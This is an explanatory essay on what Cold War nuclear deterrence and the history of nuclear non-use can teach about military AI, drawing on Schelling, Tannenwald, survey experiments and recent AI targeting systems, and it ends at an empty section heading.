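# Cold War nuclear deterrence as a guide to military AI

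## Nuclear weapons after 1945, military AI today, and how the two are compared

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it throughout the Cold War, the rivalry that lasted from the late 1940s to 1991, and nuclear-armed states still rely on it. The two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, and world stocks peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, yet neither side ever fired one at the other. Strategists, AI researchers and company executives now look to that record for guidance on artificial intelligence in war, but they disagree about how much of it applies.

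US aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing well over 100,000 people. The term "non-use" means only that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since then. It does not cover threats, tests and alerts, of which there have been many. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. In October 1962, President Kennedy promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any missile launched from Cuba. Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert in February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine. Explanations for non-use range from fear of retaliation to moral revulsion to luck.

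### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union secretly tested a bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up the radioactive debris. Even then, some senior officials in Washington at first refused to believe the result.

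The weapons then changed faster than the doctrine for using them. In November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen device, roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon by 1955. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, which cut the warning time for an attack from several hours, with bombers, to about half an hour. In 1960 the first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol, giving the United States a nuclear force that an enemy could not easily find.

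According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the United States tried to secure its numerical lead in nuclear weapons through the 1940s and 1950s. As the lead narrowed, planners considered striking first, then turned to forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. They date mutual vulnerability from the early 1960s, although in 1962 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By then, it was no longer confident that it could destroy all the Soviet warheads before some reached American cities. Both sides kept building larger and more numerous weapons, and the resulting instability led to arms control treaties from the 1970s onward. New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

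Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never declared its arsenal) and North Korea. Together they hold roughly 12,000 warheads, far fewer than in the 1980s. The political scientist Paul Bracken nonetheless considers nuclear weapons more deeply embedded in world politics than during the Cold War, because second- and third-tier powers now depend on them too. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he expects AI to spill over into nuclear forces whether or not governments intend it.

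### The basic concepts

The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The concepts that grew out of this idea are fairly simple, though people often confuse them with one another.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will cost too much or fail. The prospect of heavy cost is deterrence by punishment. The prospect of failure is deterrence by denial, which is the aim of air defences and hardened bunkers. A small inequality separates the two. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability *s* and bring a gain *G*, and would draw retaliation with probability *r* at a cost *C*. A government that weighs only these quantities attacks when

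*s* × *G* > *r* × *C*

Denial lowers *s*, while punishment raises *r* or *C*. Nuclear weapons make *C* enormous. If the damage from retaliation would be a hundred times the possible gain from the attack, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent outweighs even certain success. The inequality leaves out anger, bad information and leaders who misjudge the odds. It is also hard to test. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who observe that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", but the result would be the same if the enemy had never meant to attack.

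Compellence uses a threat to make an opponent change what it is already doing. Kennedy used compellence when he demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and deterrence when he promised to retaliate for any launch. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word "compellence", thought it was harder than deterrence because the target has to give way visibly and by some deadline.

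A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Above all, it must be able to survive a counterforce attack, which targets weapons and command systems rather than cities. When both sides have this capability, they are in a situation of mutual assured destruction (MAD), whether or not either government has chosen it as a policy.

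Analysts also distinguish two kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither gains by building up quickly in peacetime. One can exist without the other. For example, submarines that nobody can find remove the reason to strike first, but a promising new missile defence may still set off an arms race.

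Striking first can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state attacks pre-emptively when an enemy attack seems imminent, and the usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. A preventive attack comes when no enemy attack is near but the state fears its rival will be stronger in a few years, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

### What armed forces have fielded by the end of 2026

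Military AI falls into three groups. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options or targets to a human who decides. Advanced general AI matters for strategy because it might change the overall balance of power. The groups overlap in practice, and armed forces have made the most progress with decision support.

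The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew a year later after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The software now combines satellite, drone, radar and intercepted-signal data on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. On a single screen, the user selects the target, compares nearby forces by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result.

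Defense One (2026) describes the older targeting process that such software shortens. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weapons specialist then matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. The clearest example of the labour saved comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the corps used 20 people to match the output of a targeting team that had needed 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. However, the corps did this in exercises, while the 2003 team was fighting a war.

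Maven was tested in war when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With its help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, credited AI tools with doing in seconds what had taken hours or days, and said humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that Cooper did not name a system, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly described Maven's role the next day.

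These figures measure output. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the war was still unresolved in late November, with Iran striking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. According to the same account, Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

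On the first day, the US also struck a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths and Klare more than 170, most of them children. AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. A preliminary military assessment found that US maps did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use, and that it had been placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was the more likely cause, while later press accounts also cited ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. These explanations are compatible, since an old database error does more harm when reviewers have less time to catch it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, also makes reviewers more likely to miss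 such errors.

Other forces have adopted the same software. NATO (2026) says its version reached what it calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October.

Autonomous weapons are most advanced in the war between Russia and Ukraine because of radio jamming. A drone that depends on its pilot's signal fails when the enemy jams that signal. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes how Ukrainian drones cope with jamming. On the way to the target, a drone finds its position without GPS by comparing camera images of the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. Near the target, an onboard computer takes over from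 the pilot and steers the final approach. This terminal guidance is now routine. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet munitions, with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September 2026, and a defence source told Janes (2026) that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who picked the target. If a pilot chose it and the computer only finished the flight, the drone does not count. Most Ukrainian systems appear not to meet the definition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. A Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* uses the term "task-level autonomy". By contrast,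 CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Moscow has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", based on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones. Diplomats have discussed limits on such weapons for years, and the technology has continued to advance during that time.

General-purpose AI has entered military use through decision support. Palantir brought Claude, Anthropic's large language model, onto classified US networks after a partnership announced in November 2024. CSIS reports that such models answer questions in ordinary language within Maven and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

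No armed force has fielded superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The fear is that its first owner could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. The Modern War Institute takes that possibility seriously, but as a counterpoint it cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who points out that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy.

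### What scholars take from the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. They address four kinds of problem, and much of this work has little to do with deterrence. Some works cover the years around 1945, when scientists and governments tried to control a technology that barely existed. Others cover international security, including deterrence and arms races. Many discuss institutions that could serve as models, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A newer group draws on the safety rules and liability laws for nuclear power stations.

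The standard objection to the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A warhead has one function, while the same AI methods serve hospitals, banks and artillery. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy built on the comparison "conceptually flawed" for this reason. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour the nuclear model, cite three further differences identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb; AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure; and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) adds that earlier weapons changed the means available to strategists, whereas AI also shapes how they interpret aims and weigh alternatives.

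Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that they do not settle whether the nuclear comparison is useful. On Hatz's reading, the works use the nuclear past in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts precise enough to show where the cases differ. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal modelled on MAD, would have states threaten sabotage, rather than nuclear retaliation, against any rival's bid for AI dominance. The nuclear past also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve US dominance, and a plan that froze one country's lead in AI could be rejected for the same reason. Because governments once debated such a plan, ambitious proposals are easier to raise today. Hatz also considers it useful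 to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than advocates of the analogy often want. Comparing the two cases through their differences can sharpen a question or rule out a bad plan, but it gives no reason to expect that AI rivalry will turn out as peacefully as the nuclear one has so far. Hatz also reviewed only works that seek lessons from a nuclear case, which makes a favourable verdict more likely. The review left out proposals to extend existing law to AI weapons or to military decision support, which are central to much of the argument over fielded systems.

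### The features on which nuclear deterrence rests

Cold War reasoning depended on particular facts about nuclear weapons. Anyone who applies one of its conclusions to military AI has to show that the facts behind that conclusion also hold for the AI in question.

After Hiroshima, every government could estimate the destruction a nuclear war would cause without relying on an enemy's claims. Threats based on AI have had no such demonstration, so a rival may underestimate a capability it has never seen used, or believe in one that does not exist.

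The line between using and not using nuclear weapons was also clear, because a nuclear detonation in war is a single event that nobody could miss or explain away. For military AI, the line could be drawn at a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre, or at an officer who approves a machine's target list in seconds. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against overstating this contrast, since states had to negotiate the boundary between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology and repeatedly quarrelled over it. But that boundary concerned reactors and fuel, and nobody had to negotiate what counted as an atomic explosion.

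Nuclear forces could survive an attack because submarines and mobile missiles moved and hid. Their survival mattered because retaliation deters only if something is left to retaliate with. The same test for AI is what would survive a first strike and what harm it could then do. AI may also make nuclear forces less able to survive, since Bracken lists submarines and many missiles among the moving targets that AI helps to track.

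Only nine governments have nuclear weapons after eight decades. For most of the Cold War only two arsenals mattered much, so each side knew whom to threaten and whom to bargain with. By contrast, more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones in Ukraine alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*.

During the Cold War, inspectors and satellites could count missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, which are large and take years to build. Each side could check the other's totals well enough to sign treaties about them. By contrast, a drone with an autonomous targeting program can look exactly like one without it, and its owner can change the program overnight.

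## Why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945

Fear of enormous destruction helps explain why the superpowers never fired nuclear weapons at each other. It explains less well why nuclear-armed states also held back against enemies who had no nuclear weapons. Those cases are the best test of the rival explanations, because nearly every explanation predicts restraint between two nuclear powers.

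### The rival explanations

The most familiar explanation is fear of retaliation. Brodie built his case for deterrence on it in 1946, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz later stated it most boldly, writing in 1988 that the "probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" (quoted in Zatsepina 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). Robert Jervis, another political scientist, stressed the secure second strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) summarises the argument that a nuclear attack on an opponent who can still retaliate may be irrational. If fear of retaliation is the explanation, leaders should be very cautious towards nuclear-armed enemies and much less cautious towards enemies without nuclear weapons, unless those enemies have a nuclear-armed ally that might retaliate for them.

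The political scientist Nina Tannenwald considers this explanation incomplete. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she describes a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, rooted in the belief that nuclear use is wrong. Non-use alone does not prove that leaders hold this belief, so the evidence has to come from what they thought and said. The taboo can stop a leader from using nuclear weapons when doing so would otherwise be attractive. It can also shape how people classify weapons, so that they group a small atomic shell with city-destroying bombs rather than with a conventional bomb of similar power. Tannenwald claims that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation, but not the whole of it. If she is right, we should expect leaders to hold back even when nuclear weapons would help them and nobody could retaliate.

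T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes non-use as a tradition based on reputation rather than a taboo. A taboo in the strict sense forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear-armed states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. In Paul's account, leaders expect other governments to condemn whoever uses the bomb, and each decision to hold back makes any later use more conspicuous. Leaders could still break the tradition if the stakes were high enough.

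John Mueller argued in 1988 for the "essential irrelevance" of nuclear weapons to the long peace between the great powers. On this view, the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the post-war order would have kept them from fighting anyway, so the occasion for a nuclear exchange never arose. A narrower argument is that commanders may rarely have faced a target that only nuclear weapons could destroy. If so, no special inhibition is needed to explain non-use, and it should end when a suitable target appears.

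Luck could have operated alongside any of these causes, and Tannenwald accepts that it played some part. If luck explains much of the non-use, the history should contain narrow escapes and decisions that leaders never had to make because of events outside their control.

### What leaders weighed when retaliation was unlikely

The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a limited test of whether fear of retaliation explains non-use. No other country could have replied with nuclear weapons, but the United States fought no major war in those years and had few bombs. Some Americans argued for preventive war against the Soviet Union. The government never adopted the idea, but it did not renounce the bomb either. NSC 30, a policy paper of September 1948, concluded that the country had "nothing presently to gain" by settling the rules for atomic use in advance, according to a staff study published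 by the State Department (1952).

After 1945, the United States first had a real occasion to use nuclear weapons in the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and pushed American and South Korean troops back to a perimeter around the port of Pusan. In late November, Chinese forces entered the war in large numbers and threatened a second disaster. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but had little ability to threaten the United States with it. President Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off for a year.

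In Tannenwald's account of the Korean War debate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave mainly military reasons against using nuclear weapons. The stockpile was small, and they wanted to keep it for a war in Europe. They saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive atomic strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried about world opinion, and one State Department official warned that an atomic strike would affect it quite differently from a conventional one, even if the military results were identical. After Truman left the impression at a press conference that atomic use was under "active consideration", the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to argue against it. Truman later gave a moral reason: "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000."

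The military and moral reasons are hard to separate. Tannenwald points out that officers tended to find suitable targets in Korea if they favoured the bomb and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University reported many "large targets of opportunity", but an exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate enemy troops in time to bomb them. Tannenwald suggests that earlier reluctance had slowed training and planning for battlefield use, which made targets seem scarce. She may be right, but the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that bombs designed for cities were poorly suited to an army dispersed in the hills.

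Truman's restraint had limits. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the peninsula. According to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, in November 1951 a majority of Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea. Precedent still had little influence. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) could not recall the government or the public worrying much about spoiling a future tradition of non-use.

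When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he had a larger nuclear stockpile than his predecessor and fewer scruples about using it. According to Tannenwald, the stockpile had grown from 250 weapons in 1949 to nearly 1,200, and it now included battlefield weapons. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down the "false distinction" he saw between atomic and other weapons. The State Department record of a National Security Council meeting on 31 March shows that Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. But Eisenhower also worried about allies who expected their own countries to become the battleground in an atomic war, and Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time. In May the Council nevertheless approved a contingency plan that included atomic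 attacks on China if the Korean truce talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

These records are strong evidence that leaders felt a constraint, because they come from private meetings and the people describing it resented it, but they cannot show that it would have held if the talks had failed. Military doubts also persisted. According to another State Department record, one participant at a March 1953 meeting with the Joint Chiefs said that the Communist troops were dug in along 150 miles of front and made a much poorer target than the UN forces did. That comparison mattered only if the Communist side might also use atomic weapons, so fear of retaliation had not disappeared.

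According to the State Department record, Dulles reported in December 1953, after the Korean truce, that there was still "very stubborn resistance" from Britain and France to the automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the war.

A few months later, the Viet Minh besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in north-western Vietnam. A US Army planning study concluded on 25 March 1954 that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*, critics elsewhere in the military questioned the weapons' effectiveness and the political consequences, and Ridgway, by then the Army's chief of staff, helped to shelve the study. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was among those who favoured using atomic bombs, according to the National Park Service, but Eisenhower refused. Radford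 and Dulles may also have hoped to make atomic weapons internationally acceptable, as McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser, judged in a passage cited by Schelling.

Eisenhower's refusal is weaker evidence for a taboo than it first appears, because the United States did not send conventional forces into the battle either. Britain had declined to join the regional grouping Washington wanted, as Eisenhower recalls in a memoir passage reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Staying out of the war is enough to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in it.

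Vietnam is harder to explain without the taboo. The United States fought there for years and lost without coming close to using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald lists ports, bridges, railways and airfields that fairly small nuclear weapons could have destroyed. Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that such strikes might have killed fewer people than the actual war did. He recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered "very little, if at all". Officials did fear that nuclear strikes on North Vietnam might draw in China, and that defeating China might require more nuclear weapons, but the Joint Chiefs considered this danger much smaller than civilian leaders did.

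Officials also avoided even analysing the nuclear option. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he could not imagine a case for considering it. In September 1967 a White House aide listed low-yield strikes among possible measures, but called them "virtually unthinkable". Early in 1968 the US commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending the besieged marines at Khe Sanh. Officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak.

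In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, briefed State Department planners on several hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the target. The planners rejected them all, including one whose nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear detonation "in anger", whatever its effects on the target. Tannenwald's taboo would explain this reaction, but concern for civilians in Vietnam would not.

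Other evidence from Vietnam supports more practical explanations. In a classified 1967 study, four scientists advising the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, found that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little against small units under forest cover, while large American bases would be excellent targets if another power supplied nuclear weapons to the enemy. Moral reluctance was also much weaker under Richard Nixon. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, although Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government ever had. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo restrained their administration mainly because breaking it would have been politically damaging, which is close to Paul's explanation.

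Other countries also refrained from using nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. States without nuclear weapons also attacked states that had them, as Argentina did in the Falklands and Iraq did against Israel in 1991. Tannenwald thinks the attackers may have counted on the taboo to protect them. They could also have judged that the stakes were too low for a nuclear reply.

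No single explanation fits the whole period. In 1950, the United States held back largely because it had few bombs and doubted that there were suitable targets for them. Fear of retaliation explains the superpowers' caution towards each other from the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to Soviet attack. American leaders worried about allies and foreign opinion during the wars in both Korea and Vietnam. Personal moral conviction seems to have mattered for Truman and McNamara but much less for Eisenhower and Nixon. By 1964, the precedent of non-use had itself become a reason for restraint. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," Johnson said that September, adding that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order".

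### A line both sides can recognise

Schelling had already explained why such a precedent would be one of no use at all rather than some low level of use. Schelling (1980) considers, in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, two enemies who want to keep a war limited but cannot negotiate openly. Each has to guess which limit the other will observe. A limit can work only if both sides can identify it and each expects the other to do so.

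Borders often serve as limits in war. During the Korean War, the land north of the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, differed little from the land to the south, but an army that crossed the river would have had no other obvious place to stop. Each side observed the border in its own way. American aircraft never bombed airbases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips on their way to attack, so that their missions technically began in Korea.

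A rule against any use of nuclear weapons is simple to define, but once someone has used one, there are few obvious places to stop. By 1960 nuclear weapons came in an almost continuous range of sizes, and armed forces could deliver them in many ways against many kinds of target. A limit of five kilotons would be no more obvious than one of four or ten. If a rule allowed only military targets, the two sides would still have to argue about whether ports and railway yards counted.

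Schelling illustrated the point with a game in which several people each write down a limit on nuclear use without consulting one another, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. A detailed formula, however sensible, will probably match nobody else's, while a simple limit has a good chance of matching. If two players each pick at random from the same 20 equally plausible limits, they match 5 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of picking "none", they match at least 81 per cent of the time.

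The first use of nuclear weapons in a war would be especially dangerous because "no limits at all" is also a simple rule, and the two sides could easily fall back on it. Schelling expected a first use to discredit the limit in later wars too, because each side would have evidence that the other might not respect it. This concern explains why people opposed even nuclear devices that seemed fairly harmless in themselves. Critics of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill with radiation while limiting damage to buildings, feared that it would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Others objected to using nuclear explosions to dig canals because this would get people used to nuclear detonations.

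Soviet spending is some evidence that Moscow also recognised the line between conventional and nuclear war. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. Schelling reasoned that these aircraft would have been useless if any European war was bound to become nuclear.

The argument explains where a limit is likely to settle once both sides want one, but it does not show that they always will. Governments could also weaken the limit deliberately. Schelling observed that a state wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons should first make them seem ordinary, perhaps by using them in earth-moving projects. He also could not say what would follow a breach. People might feel the horror of Hiroshima again, more strongly, or governments might conclude that nuclear weapons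 were effective and start treating them as usable.

The disagreement between explanations matters more in practice when nuclear weapons are small and accurate. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) separates the nuclear taboo from the rule against killing civilians, which earlier writers often treated together. A precise strike on an isolated military site may seem acceptable to people who object mainly to civilian deaths, but not to people who object to any nuclear explosion. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* describes how advocates could present a small nuclear strike as the more humane choice if a conventional campaign would kill more people. Schelling's argument gives a reason to reject that case, because even a small weapon would cross the line against nuclear use, and its size would not restore that line.

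### What survey experiments show

Since 2013 researchers have tested the nuclear taboo by asking people to choose between nuclear and conventional attacks. In the first of these studies, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a national sample of several hundred Americans a mock news report about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, varying how likely each type of strike was to destroy it. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance. The researchers concluded that norms only weakly constrained these choices.

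In 2017 Sagan and Valentino presented Americans with a scenario modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In the scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bombing, and 59 per cent would have approved of it. When the number of civilian deaths rose to two million, 48 per cent still preferred the bombing.

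Later studies found that the answers depended heavily on the scenario and on what participants had just read. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar patterns in Britain, France and Israel, although the British were less willing to support nuclear use. Goddard and Larkin add that people in these studies preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal, and that support for nuclear strikes fell as civilian deaths rose. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment, reminders of the ethical and legal rules against targeting civilians reduced support for bombing the city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found a similar effect from vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support among Japanese, South Korean and American participants for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

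Together the experiments cast serious doubt on the idea that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. If they did, their opposition should not weaken when the conventional alternative is less likely to succeed. Participants' aversion to nuclear weapons is closer to a strong preference than to a taboo, since many still prefer conventional weapons when they work equally well, and moral arguments can change their answers.

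The results are weaker evidence of what a president would do. Participants receive exact estimates of deaths and success that no real adviser could guarantee. They bear no responsibility for the outcome, have no allies to consult, and do not have to live with the precedent. When asked only whether they would approve of a strike, they may support a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. Truman did not order the use of atomic weapons in Korea, even though most Americans supported it in November 1951.

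Public opinion could still influence leaders. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Responsiveness* on 103 sitting British parliamentarians and on 420 US and 406 UK government employees. The government employees worked in policy roles, and the researchers recruited them through an online platform. Participants imagined themselves as the national security adviser in three crises. In the first, Iran had ignored a public threat of nuclear retaliation and used chemical weapons against their country's bases, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, while a conventional strike had a moderate chance and would cause less collateral damage.

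Some participants then read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, while others read that 81 per cent opposed it. The table shows how many said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike.

| Group | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The increase was statistically significant for both groups of government employees. For parliamentarians it just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054), probably because the sample was small.

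Polls mattered less in the second crisis, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Support for nuclear retaliation was 9 to 11 percentage points higher when the public favoured it, but the difference was statistically significant only among UK government employees. In the third crisis, participants judged India's threat to retaliate against Pakistan. All three groups considered nuclear retaliation more likely when they read that the Indian public supported it.

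The Iran result fits Paul's tradition better than Tannenwald's taboo. A third of the American officials were likely to recommend a nuclear first strike even when four-fifths of the public opposed it, and officials became more willing when a strike was less politically damaging. But Smetana and colleagues chose the situations where nuclear use was most plausible, and very few of the participants would ever advise a president or prime minister on such a decision. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of what a real war cabinet would recommend. The more useful finding is that public opinion can restrain officials or encourage them.

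### How much one history can prove

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant. The powers kept building weapons, but no such war occurred. However, eighty years without nuclear use provide surprisingly little evidence that the danger was always small.

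Suppose the chance of nuclear use in war is *p* every year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For eighty years this gives:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, and even stronger evidence against Snow's near-certainty. It barely distinguishes a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, because eighty years without nuclear use in war are only about twice as likely under the lower figure. But over the next eighty years, the chance of nuclear use would be about 55 per cent at the higher risk and 8 per cent at the lower.

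The risk of nuclear use was concentrated in crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962, so the eighty years since 1945 provide far fewer than eighty independent tests. If there had been a dozen serious crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, the world would have had a 54 per cent chance of getting through them all. The number of nuclear powers has also changed. The record includes four years with one and decades dominated by two, so it provides limited evidence about a world with nine.

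It is hard to estimate the probability of nuclear use from near misses, because a false alarm that ends safely can mean that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. Any estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Zatsepina cites a 2014 review of past incidents by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who judged the risk of inadvertent nuclear use to be higher than people had thought. Other incidents may still be secret.

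Some apparent cases of restraint are not evidence that the taboo worked, because China's decisions meant that the United States never had to choose whether to use nuclear weapons. In 1953, China accepted a truce before Eisenhower got as far as carrying out the atomic plan. In 1955, during a crisis over the Taiwan-held island of Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The United States shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, but China did not invade.

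The fullest published records of decisions about nuclear use are American, so historians know much less about what Soviet, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani leaders considered. Survival also biases the evidence, because a full nuclear exchange would have killed many of the people who might now be studying it. People alive today are therefore more likely to see a peaceful record than the original odds would justify. This bias is much smaller for limited use. If the United States had dropped three small bombs at Dien Bien Phu, almost everyone would have survived, and historians would have recorded the attack.

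## Whether similar restraint could form around military AI

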